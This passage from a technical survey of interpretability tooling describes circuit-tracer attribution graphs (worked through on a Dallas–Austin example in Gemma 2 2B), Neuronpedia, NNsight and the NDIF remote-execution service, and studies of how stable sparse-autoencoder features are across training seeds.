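Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $c_t$ is a constant. $J_{s \to t}$ is the fixed matrix that describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry information from $s$ to $t$. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it adds 2 to that feature's input. If the token "Dallas" adds 0.5 and nothing else contributes, the total input is 2.5. Without the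 Texas feature, it would be 0.5.

A prompt can activate thousands of features, so calculating the effect between each pair separately would take too long. The program uses a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. The pass starts at the input of one target feature and works back towards the prompt, which gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target at once. The program blocks paths through other MLPs, because those effects are indirect and appear in the graph as chains of edges. Earlier methods either switched features off one at a time and reran the model, or estimated the result from gradients, which Hanna and colleagues describe as faster but less accurate. With transcoders and frozen attention, the direct effects are exact, but only for the frozen version of the model.

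Each backward pass fills in one row of a matrix that has a row and a column for every node. The program fills in the rows for the outputs first, then those for the features. By default, the outputs are the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95% of the probability. In version 0.5.0, Hanna and colleagues set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes and process 256 targets at a time, so a full graph takes about 30 batches. These settings come from the documentation in a release packaged from a copy of the code outside the project's main repository.

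The limit exists because long prompts quickly become impractical. Suppose 30 features are active per token in each of 26 layers. A ten-token prompt then has 7,800 active features, and a matrix of their effects on each other has about 61 million entries, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte at 4 bytes each. A hundred-token prompt has ten times as many features and a hundred times as many entries, which take up about 24 gigabytes.

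The error nodes, one for each layer and token, also have columns in the matrix. With them included, the contributions add up to the values that the original model computed on the prompt. An error node affects later nodes but has no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

#### Pruning, grouping and testing

A graph with thousands of nodes is too dense to read, so the program keeps only the most influential ones. It uses a procedure from Ameisen and colleagues, which takes the absolute value of every direct effect and rescales the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

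$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

In a small example graph, the output "Austin" receives 6 from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature for capital cities and −1 from an error node. By absolute value, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Texas feature receives 4 from the token "Dallas" and 1 from another error node, while the feature for capital cities receives all its input from the token "capital". The influence on the output is then $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ for "Dallas", 0.3 for "capital", and 0.1 and 0.12 for the two error nodes.

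At the default setting of 0.8, the program keeps nodes, starting with the most influential, until they account for 80% of the total influence. In this example, it keeps both features and both tokens and drops the error nodes. It then prunes the edges in a similar way. The replacement score, a common measure of how well the transcoders account for an output, is the share of the influence that traces back to the prompt instead of to an error node. Here it is $0.48 + 0.3 = 0.78$.

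The researcher has to do the remaining steps by hand in the interface, clicking on a node to see the text on which its feature is most active, naming the feature, and grouping features with similar roles into a "supernode". The page's URL stores the whole annotated circuit, so the researcher can share it by sending the link.

To test the circuit, the researcher chooses a feature by its layer, position and number, gives it a new value, and reruns the model. The program can do this for any prompt, even without a graph, and can keep the change active while the model writes several words. For example, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). They found separate features for basketball and Spanish, and set the Spanish ones to −2 times their original values. The model continued in English, still writing about basketball.

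### The Dallas example

Lindsey, Ameisen and others at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of an internal representation of Texas. Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to see whether the much smaller Gemma 2 2B does the same. They loaded a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, computed a graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and labelled its features by hand. (Their chart of the results words the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

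An annotated graph of the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia reduces the computation to 19 features in five groups. Six of these features, from layers 4 to 20, make up the "Texas" group, and all six are active at the token "Dallas". Other groups cover the words "capital" and "state" and the prediction of a capital city. A second graph, for the same question about Oakland, contains features for California.

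If the model uses the Texas features to choose the city, replacing them with the California features should produce California's capital. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features at the token "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably their value on the Oakland prompt. They confined the change to layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. The model's five most likely next tokens changed as follows:

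| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

Sacramento, which was not in the top five before, now ranks first, and the probability of Austin falls by four-fifths. "San" is probably the start of another Californian city's name, such as San Francisco. These changes are good evidence that the model looks up a city using a representation of the state, because the researchers left the request for a capital unchanged. But multiplying by −4 and 10 pushes the features far outside their usual range, so the test shows that the features can determine the answer but is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal strength. Austin might keep some of its probability because of the model's shortcuts straight from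 Dallas to Austin.

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how to test the two steps separately, and anyone can repeat the test on Neuronpedia without writing code. Suppressing the group of features for "capital" made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the group for "Texas" made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Each time, the model lost one part of the reasoning and kept the other. Lin calls this "pretty strong evidence" for the circuit, but not proof. I think a wrong explanation would have been unlikely to predict both answers.

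### Fitting the work onto a free GPU

The transcoders for a model are often much larger than the model itself. Gemma 2 2B takes up about 5 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and its activations have 2,304 entries. In the cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, each feature has 13.5 decoder vectors on average. All the decoders together therefore take up

$$2.5 \times 10^{6} \times 13.5 \times 2304 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 155\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

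Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser, offers a free GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory. A graph uses only the decoder vectors of features that are active on the prompt, and for 7,500 active features these take up less than half a gigabyte. Hanna and colleagues therefore leave the decoders on disk and load them onto the GPU only for calculations that use them, which keeps the memory required close to that of the model alone.

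The program needs every encoder to find out which features are active, but each feature has only one encoder. The encoders of Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders, which have about 16,000 features per layer, take up about 2 gigabytes and fit on the free GPU beside the model. Those of the large cross-layer transcoder take up 11.5 gigabytes and would not fit, although version 0.5.0 can leave encoders on disk as well. Reading from disk takes time, so a GPU with more memory computes graphs faster.

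Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. In the version they describe, the model has to fit on a single GPU. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes, which leaves some room on a 40-gigabyte card for the encoders and the calculation.

The documentation of version 0.5.0 lists transcoders for these models:

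| Model | Sizes | Transcoders | Listed in the November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Per-layer; cross-layer | Yes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Per-layer | Yes |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20B | Cross-layer | No |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B, base and chat-tuned | Per-layer | No |

Users can add other models to circuit-tracer. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced that version 0.3.1 works with any model in Transformers, the most widely used library for open-weight models, once the user writes a short description of where the model's parts are. This relies on NNsight, a separate library for reading and changing a model's internals, which is slower and uses more memory than the default. An update in April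 2026 added transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, such as a set trained by researchers at Meta. Someone still has to train transcoders for any model that lacks them.

The larger models on the list need more than modest hardware. Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 gigabytes before the program loads any transcoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that the computing resources needed for circuit analysis can grow very large for bigger models. It recommends considering transcoders with 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, even though the wider ones give a richer analysis. The hardware savings are therefore clearest for models of up to about 14 billion parameters.

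### What Neuronpedia hosts

Neuronpedia gives each feature a page, called a dashboard, that shows the passages where the feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes. Without the dashboards, users would have to run a large body of text through the model to collect this information. Chanin and colleagues report that by January 2026 the site had dashboards for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2 alone, across ten Gemma 3 models, with some still to be uploaded.

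Most features also have a label written by a language model. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, earlier labels were often unhelpful in graphs because the labelling model was given only the text on which a feature was active, and many features are better described by what they predict. Feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B, which belongs to the capital-city group in the Dallas graph, had a label that mixed locations, political words and code. When the labelling model was also given the tokens that the feature promotes, it produced the label "cities". The new method also changed another feature's label from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the next token was always 8. Lin expects the new method to do worse on subtle patterns over longer passages.

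On Neuronpedia, a user can type a prompt and receive an attribution graph within seconds. Users can save and share graphs, and researchers can upload graphs computed elsewhere, with other programs or for other models. Researchers at Goodfire, for example, uploaded one for GPT-2. A group with its own hardware can therefore use the interface for models that Neuronpedia doesn't run.

Lin reported in June 2025 that users had made almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks. By August, the total had only just passed 7,000. Many early users probably tried the tool without going on to use it for research. These figures don't measure how many graphs led to a published result, or how many researchers computed graphs on their own machines.

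#### What users can run without a GPU

In August 2025, Neuronpedia could compute graphs for two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Prompts for Qwen3 4B were limited to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, and users could not yet intervene on the model. Lin pointed out that Qwen3 4B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so graphs might show whether the written reasoning matches what happens inside the model. The 64-token limit meant users could study only the beginning of most such reasoning.

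Neuronpedia has since relaxed several of these restrictions. *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (Neuronpedia, November 2025) announced interventions for Qwen3 4B and the option to recompute a Gemma 2 2B graph with a different set of transcoders, so users can quickly check whether a finding depends on one dictionary. Graphs for Gemma 3 followed in January 2026. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) added Qwen3 1.7B, with a new type of graph that includes attention. Neither 2026 announcement gives a maximum prompt length, so it is unclear whether the 64-token limit still applies.

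Neuronpedia supports much larger models for users who only want to view or change features. Since November 2025, it has run Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE for one layer. Researchers can submit up to four prompts at a time, each up to 256 tokens long, and get back the most active features. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than most researchers have on a single GPU. Because the SAE covers only one layer, researchers can see which features are present there but not how the model computed them.

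Programs can also use Neuronpedia. The site limits each user's requests, but Lin says researchers can ask for a higher limit at no charge. Anyone can download the dashboards and labels in bulk, and the site's code is open source. The accompanying datasets totaled 4 terabytes in March 2025, according to the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*. If the service closed or dropped a model, another group with the machines to run the models could in principle host the same material.

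### Comparing eleven kinds of transcoder

The shared tools also made it easier for organisations to divide up research on the method. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published *The Circuits Research Landscape*. Four teams had split the work of training and testing eleven kinds of transcoder. Lin thinks this work would have been slower and more burdensome for any one team alone.

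Most of the comparisons used the 12-layer GPT-2 Small and 100 million tokens of training text. Lindsey and colleagues measured the replacement score on 260 prompts. They gave the per-layer transcoders about 131,000 features per layer and the cross-layer ones about 33,000, so that both had roughly the same number of parameters.

The cross-layer transcoders generally did better even at equal size, but Lindsey and colleagues say the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". This is good news for users of the released suites, since most of the larger models have only per-layer transcoders. The activation function made less difference. JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders but needed careful tuning, and TopK was a sound alternative that needed less tuning.

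Skip connections, the direct linear paths in half of Gemma Scope 2's transcoders, have had mixed results. On GPT-2, they lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score, possibly because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, they helped somewhat overall. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes them as strictly beneficial and recommends them for attribution graphs. The findings may disagree because they involve different models or different measures of quality. Researchers who study Gemma 3 can compute the same graph using transcoders with and without skip connections and compare the scores.

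Lindsey and colleagues also trained the transcoders further so that a model with all its MLPs replaced would make predictions closer to the original's. This reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. So a replacement that matches the model's outputs better does not necessarily give a graph that explains more of them.

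They found that the best graphs came from training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the researcher finally wants, then pruning the rest. Shuffling the training data, which requires a lot of storage or memory, made little difference to quality. EleutherAI released a training library for groups with few GPUs, and the collaboration released cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

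These comparisons are useful only if a transcoder is worth having. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they trace circuits on the neurons directly. If their result holds widely, researchers could trace circuits in any open-weight model without first training or downloading a dictionary. The neurons would still need labels, and even a sparse circuit might be hard to read.

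### What the graphs leave out

Because circuit-tracer freezes the attention patterns, the Dallas graph does not show why the last token attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. The attention step may be the most important part of the computation for questions that depend mainly on finding the right word in the prompt.

Kamath and colleagues developed a method at Anthropic in July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between features. In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that use related work by OpenMOSS, a research group that replaces attention layers as well as MLPs with sparse features. Lin and colleagues explain that a user can select one of these attention features and see which pairs of features, one at each of two positions, made the model attend from one position to the other. So far, Neuronpedia offers this only for Qwen3 1.7B.

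Users can at least measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. A replacement score of 0.72, about what Lindsey and colleagues obtained on GPT-2, means that 28% of the influence on the output comes from something the transcoders missed. Below each graph, Neuronpedia displays this score and a more lenient one called completeness, which gives partial credit to paths that pass through readable features before they end at an error node. A user who sees a low score knows that an important mechanism may be missing, but can't tell from the score what it is.

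Even a graph with few errors can misrepresent how a model works. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with operations resembling trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, as if the model used a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not the relations between inputs. Studying many related prompts together might recover the general method, but circuit-tracer computes one graph at a time, and combining graphs is still an open problem.

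The graphs are also better at explaining why a model gave one answer than why it didn't give another. For example, a safety researcher may want to know why a model did not refuse a harmful request. If something suppressed the refusal features, they might be inactive and so absent from the graph.

Finally, people still do most of the interpretation. The software can compute a graph in seconds, but Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping features as "highly manual". Automatic labels help with the labelling, and some researchers have started to automate the grouping. Giuseppe Birardi's method, which Neuronpedia featured in November 2025, tests each feature on a set of short prompts and groups features that respond alike. On circuits for US capitals, its groups were easier to interpret than those from a method based on geometry alone, but the resulting subgraphs had a replacement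 score of only about 0.54. No one has yet shown that such methods work on questions whose answers the researchers don't already know. Until someone does, a group with no hardware can obtain as many graphs as it likes but can study only as many as its members have time to read.

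## Running experiments on shared remote models: NNsight and NDIF

People can use Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer without a large GPU if the model is small or the Neuronpedia website already supports what they want to do. Someone who wants to try a new method on a very large model still needs somewhere to run it. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory at 2 bytes per parameter, so it needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. The researcher also has to split the model across those GPUs and adapt the experiment code to the split.

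The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), developed by a team at Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models loaded on a public cluster and lets researchers choose which methods to use on them. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, the free Python library that circuit-tracer can also use, and send them to the cluster. Because the cluster holds the model in memory, researchers need less hardware of their own for many methods.

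*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced both at the ICLR conference in 2025, surveyed 184 studies of open-weight models and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used only models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

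### One experiment, step by step

A researcher can use an intervention called activation patching to test whether Llama 3.1 8B has identified a landmark by layer 5. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of", copies the layer 5 activation for "Colosseum" over the one for "Louvre", and checks whether the answer to the second prompt changes.

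The researcher gives NNsight the name of the model, and NNsight downloads a skeleton that lists the model's parts and the shapes of its parameters, but not their values. The researcher then opens a block of code and writes instructions to copy the activation from one prompt to the other and save the model's final output. The model hasn't run yet, so the activations don't exist. The code works with placeholders instead, and NNsight records each operation on a placeholder as a node in a graph.

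When the block ends, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where it joins the queue for that model. The server runs both prompts through the copy of the model already in memory. Once layer 5 has produced its output, the server does the copying, and the later layers continue from the changed activation. The server deletes each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needs it. It returns only what the researcher asked to save, here the next-token scores. The top answer for the Louvre is now "Rome" instead of "Paris".

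Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded experiment an intervention graph. They treat the model as a graph with values $V$ and operations $A$, and the researcher's edit as a second, smaller graph with values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of edges join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The edges in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, pass values such as the "Colosseum" activation from the model to the edit. The edges in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, pass the edited values back to the model's next operation. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an edit at layer 5 cannot depend on layer 10's output in the same run. A researcher who needs that can put two runs into one request, called a session, and the server keeps the values from the first run for use in the second.

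The graph contains only the experiment, so the researcher doesn't have to know how the server runs the model. If the model is split across several GPUs, the server collects the pieces of an activation, applies the researcher's operations to the whole, and splits it again. The same code therefore works on a small local model and on a large one at NDIF, with one setting changed. NNsight can also test an experiment with fake activations that have the right shapes but no values, which catches many mistakes before the request joins the queue.

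With this approach, researchers can write almost any experiment they could write for a local model in PyTorch, the library that most open-weight models run on. For example, they can read and change activations, compute gradients, or train a probe. Circuit-tracer offers only one method, and only for models that have transcoders.

NNsight has since changed how it records an experiment. Its documentation now describes a version that extracts the user's code from the block, compiles it, and runs it in a separate thread. The code still runs only when the model runs, so the experiment above would look much the same to the researcher.

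### What sharing saves, and what it costs the user

A computing cluster usually gives each researcher whole machines for a fixed period. The researcher loads a private copy of the model, and the GPUs sit idle while the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. Ten researchers studying a 70-billion-parameter model this way need ten copies, or about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory. Sharing one copy takes 140 gigabytes plus some working space. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF tasks can last only a fraction of a second, which is far too short for a cluster that allocates machines by the job.

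On NDIF, an edit applies during a single run and leaves the stored model unchanged, and users who need parameters work with a copy of them. This keeps one person's edits from affecting the results of others who share the model. A user who lacks the developer's permission to download a model can't use it on NDIF either, because NNsight gets the skeleton from Hugging Face, where most developers publish their models.

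Users who share a model have to wait their turn. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, the server ran requests one after another. They simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, who each sent Llama 3.1 8B a prompt of up to 24 tokens and asked for the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. These requests were very small, so someone waiting behind a user who is training a probe would wait much longer. They plan to combine several users' prompts into one run, which would shorten the queue.

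#### Timings on an uncrowded server

In the other tests, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed how long a model takes to load and how long activation patching takes on a batch of 32 prompts. They first compared NNsight with three other libraries for changing activations, all on the same machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Patching Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with each of them, so using NNsight locally costs no speed. They then compared running NNsight on that machine with sending the same experiment to NDIF. The times are in seconds:

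| Model | Loading, own machine | Patching, own machine | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution improves running times for models of 3 billion parameters or more, but their figures support this only if model loading time is included. The patching itself was slower through NDIF at every size, because the request and the results have to travel over the network.

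Someone with a suitable machine can load the model once and then run many batches. For Llama 3.1 70B, NDIF saves 42.9 seconds at the start but adds 0.38 seconds to each batch, so the private machine is faster overall after about 114 batches. For the 8B model, it is faster after nine. A typical study probably needs more batches than that. NDIF therefore mainly benefits people who don't have four H100s, and who would presumably accept an extra second per batch.

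### What NDIF offers now

In 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* describes the hardware as one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. They belong to Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. *The Fabric* confirms the two types of GPU but doesn't give the numbers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory according to NCSA's *Delta*, and an A40 has 48 according to NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network*, which gives a total of

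$$8 \times 141 + 24 \times 48 = 1128 + 1152 = 2280 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The true capacity may be larger, since the US National Science Foundation, which funds NDIF, also mentions a second NCSA cluster called DeltaAI in *NAIRR at 2 years*.

This is a lot for one research group but not for a national service. NDIF lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Presumably the hot models are always loaded and the warm ones are loaded on request. At 2 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 of the 1,128 gigabytes on the H200 server, which leaves too little room for DeepSeek R1 even at 1 byte per parameter. If one group is using either model on that server, a group that wants the other has to wait.

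Besides these four models, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. A researcher could use checkpoints to study when a mechanism first appears.

Access is free, and according to NDIF's *Get Started*, new users only need to install NNsight and register for a key. But the computing resources are for researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. People who don't want to write code can run some experiments in a browser tool called Workbench.

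NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and over 1,200 members in its online chat community. Since NNsight also runs on users' own machines, far fewer papers could have needed the shared hardware. *NDIF*, a poster abstract by the Northeastern team, says that work with NDIF has covered how models represent concepts across languages, process sentences, and handle questions about what other people believe. None of this work requires a particular feature dictionary, so NDIF seems to support a broader range of research than the dictionary suites do.

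### The European pilot

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of a European counterpart to NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The team installed NDIF's open-source software on a server with eight 48-gigabyte GPUs. Between 12 May and 25 June 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries used it for free, and another 13 had applied.

Three models filled the server for most of that time. A 70-billion-parameter model took up five GPUs, an 8-billion-parameter model took two, and GPT-2 Small took one. The two larger models were versions of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. GPT-2 Small needs well under a gigabyte of memory, but the software could not put two models on one GPU, so nearly all the memory on its GPU went unused.

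Use grew slowly and peaked in late June at over 700 requests in one day. If each request had taken 2.4 seconds, as patching the 70B model did in the NDIF tests, that day's requests would have kept the model busy for only about 28 minutes. The Ansbach GPUs are slower and real requests vary, but the calculation shows why one copy of the model can serve many people and suggests that computing speed was not the main difficulty.

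Users complained mostly about data transfer and interruptions. Downloading activations sometimes took up to half an hour, and models split across several GPUs occasionally crashed. The amount of data depends heavily on how the user writes the experiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation for one token at one layer takes about 8 kilobytes, so 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each produce about 8 gigabytes per layer, or about 260 gigabytes across all 32 layers. Downloading all of it at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of the NDIF tests, takes over an hour. If the user instead has the server compute one number per prompt, such as the difference in score between "Rome" and "Paris", the download is a few dozen kilobytes.

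Respondents rated eDIF 4.2 out of 5 for onboarding and ease of use. About half estimated that it had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third said 30% to 50%. However, Heithoff and colleagues note that few participants gave feedback, and the percentages are consistent with as few as six respondents.

Participants in the pilot mainly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, and only occasionally the 70B model. They also asked for modern compact models such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some wanted larger ones too. These choices bear on the case for remote execution, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that researchers study small models partly because large ones are hard to run. A six-week pilot with 16 people cannot settle this, and careful researchers try out code on a small model first. But the pilot suggests that many would keep working on small models even with free access to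 a large one, perhaps because experiments on them are quicker and there is more earlier work to compare with.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the system on another university's cluster. The software needed only minor changes for the cluster's AMD GPUs. The time limit on each job caused more trouble, because a shared model has to stay loaded permanently. A university with a large cluster therefore can't turn part of it into a service like NDIF without changing how it allocates machines. At the end of the pilot, Ansbach planned to keep its server running for selected users and was negotiating for access to H200s at Heilbronn University.

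### Other ways to share a model

Petals, an open-source system from 2023, spreads the layers of a large model over many volunteers' computers. It needs no central cluster, but it works only as long as enough volunteers stay connected. It also cannot run a researcher's code on the volunteers' machines, so a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download it, edit it on their own computer and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed Petals and NDIF on the same kind of single-GPU server and found them about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because the activations never left the server.

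Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, gives its researchers remote access to the activations of its models. Garçon lets users run arbitrary code, which could interfere with other people's work, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. The intervention graph was meant to let users share one copy by limiting them to a known set of operations. If NDIF's servers now run compiled user code, as NNsight does locally, they need another safeguard to stop users from interfering with each other.

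Researchers can't use NDIF itself to study GPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that a company could run the same software on its own servers and give outsiders access to activations without handing over the model, and they encourage companies to do this. But a company might worry about how much outsiders could learn about the model from its activations.

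### Using remote models with dictionaries

With feature dictionaries and remote execution, a researcher could study a model's features without a GPU of their own. Llama Scope has dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and NDIF keeps that model loaded. The researcher could request the activations at one layer from NDIF and use a laptop to find which features are active, since a dictionary with 32,000 features takes up only about half a gigabyte. To test a feature, the researcher would send back its direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, and NDIF would add it to the activation in the next run.

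This usually isn't possible for the largest models on NDIF, because none of the four suites covers a model with more than 35 billion parameters. A group that wants dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 405B has to train them, and NDIF does little to make the training easier. At 60 megabytes per second, downloading the 65 terabytes of activations for one place in Llama 3.1 8B would take more than twelve days, and the 405B model's activation vectors are four times as long.

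The alternative is to train on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B and for fine-tuning a 70B model with a small set of added weights, both through NDIF. Training a dictionary is a much bigger job. One large dictionary takes eight chips about a day, by the Gemma Scope estimate, even with the activations already on disk. If the server handled requests strictly in turn, everyone else who wanted that model would have to wait for the training to finish. Participants in the eDIF pilot listed the lack of integrated support for remote dictionary learning among the problems that slowed them down.

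Attribution graphs could also combine the two kinds of sharing. In 2025, circuit-tracer's developers said it would soon run on NDIF. Its NNsight option is a necessary step, but the documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, calls this option experimental and warns some functions may be missing. NNsight can run models locally as well as remotely, so the option doesn't mean that circuit-tracer works on NDIF, and its developers don't appear to have announced that it does. The server would probably also need to hold the transcoders, because the backward passes use them. For now, researchers who want attribution graphs should plan to use their own GPU, a rented one or Neuronpedia.

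## What a released dictionary cannot do: the case for compute of one's own

A downloaded feature dictionary comes from one training run on one model, with the text, size and sparsity that the publisher chose. A project that needs to change any of these has to train a new dictionary, and hosted services such as Neuronpedia and NDIF do little to help with training. This is the main reason to think that releases replace only part of the compute independent researchers need. How much this limits them depends on how often their projects need a different dictionary and what it costs to train one.

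### Another training run finds other features

An SAE starts training with random weights generated from a number called the seed. If dictionaries simply listed the concepts a model uses, the seed would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using Pythia 160M, a small open-weight model. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same MLP, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed.

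The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they had to pair the features up first. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner in the other dictionary and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features passed, and for dictionaries with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

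Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in a second dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never learn that the country-name feature exists.

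*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier reports of high agreement came from smaller dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, an older design that was also more stable in their tests. The large dictionaries that publishers now release are therefore more likely to vary with the seed.

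DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the first Gemma Scope. Other researchers had used these dictionaries to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed. Two dictionaries may contain similar features because the model keeps a concept from one layer to the next, or partly because they started from similar weights. Separating these explanations requires retraining at least one of the dictionaries with a different seed.

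#### How much the unstable features matter

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best reply to this objection. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and on a billion tokens, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About half of the features reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared at most 5% of the time. With the JumpReLU design, which both Gemma Scopes use, only 3% to 5% of features were that unstable.

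They then switched features off to see what the SAE lost. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they switched off four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Switching off the unstable features still made little difference to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things, such as punctuation and fragments of words.

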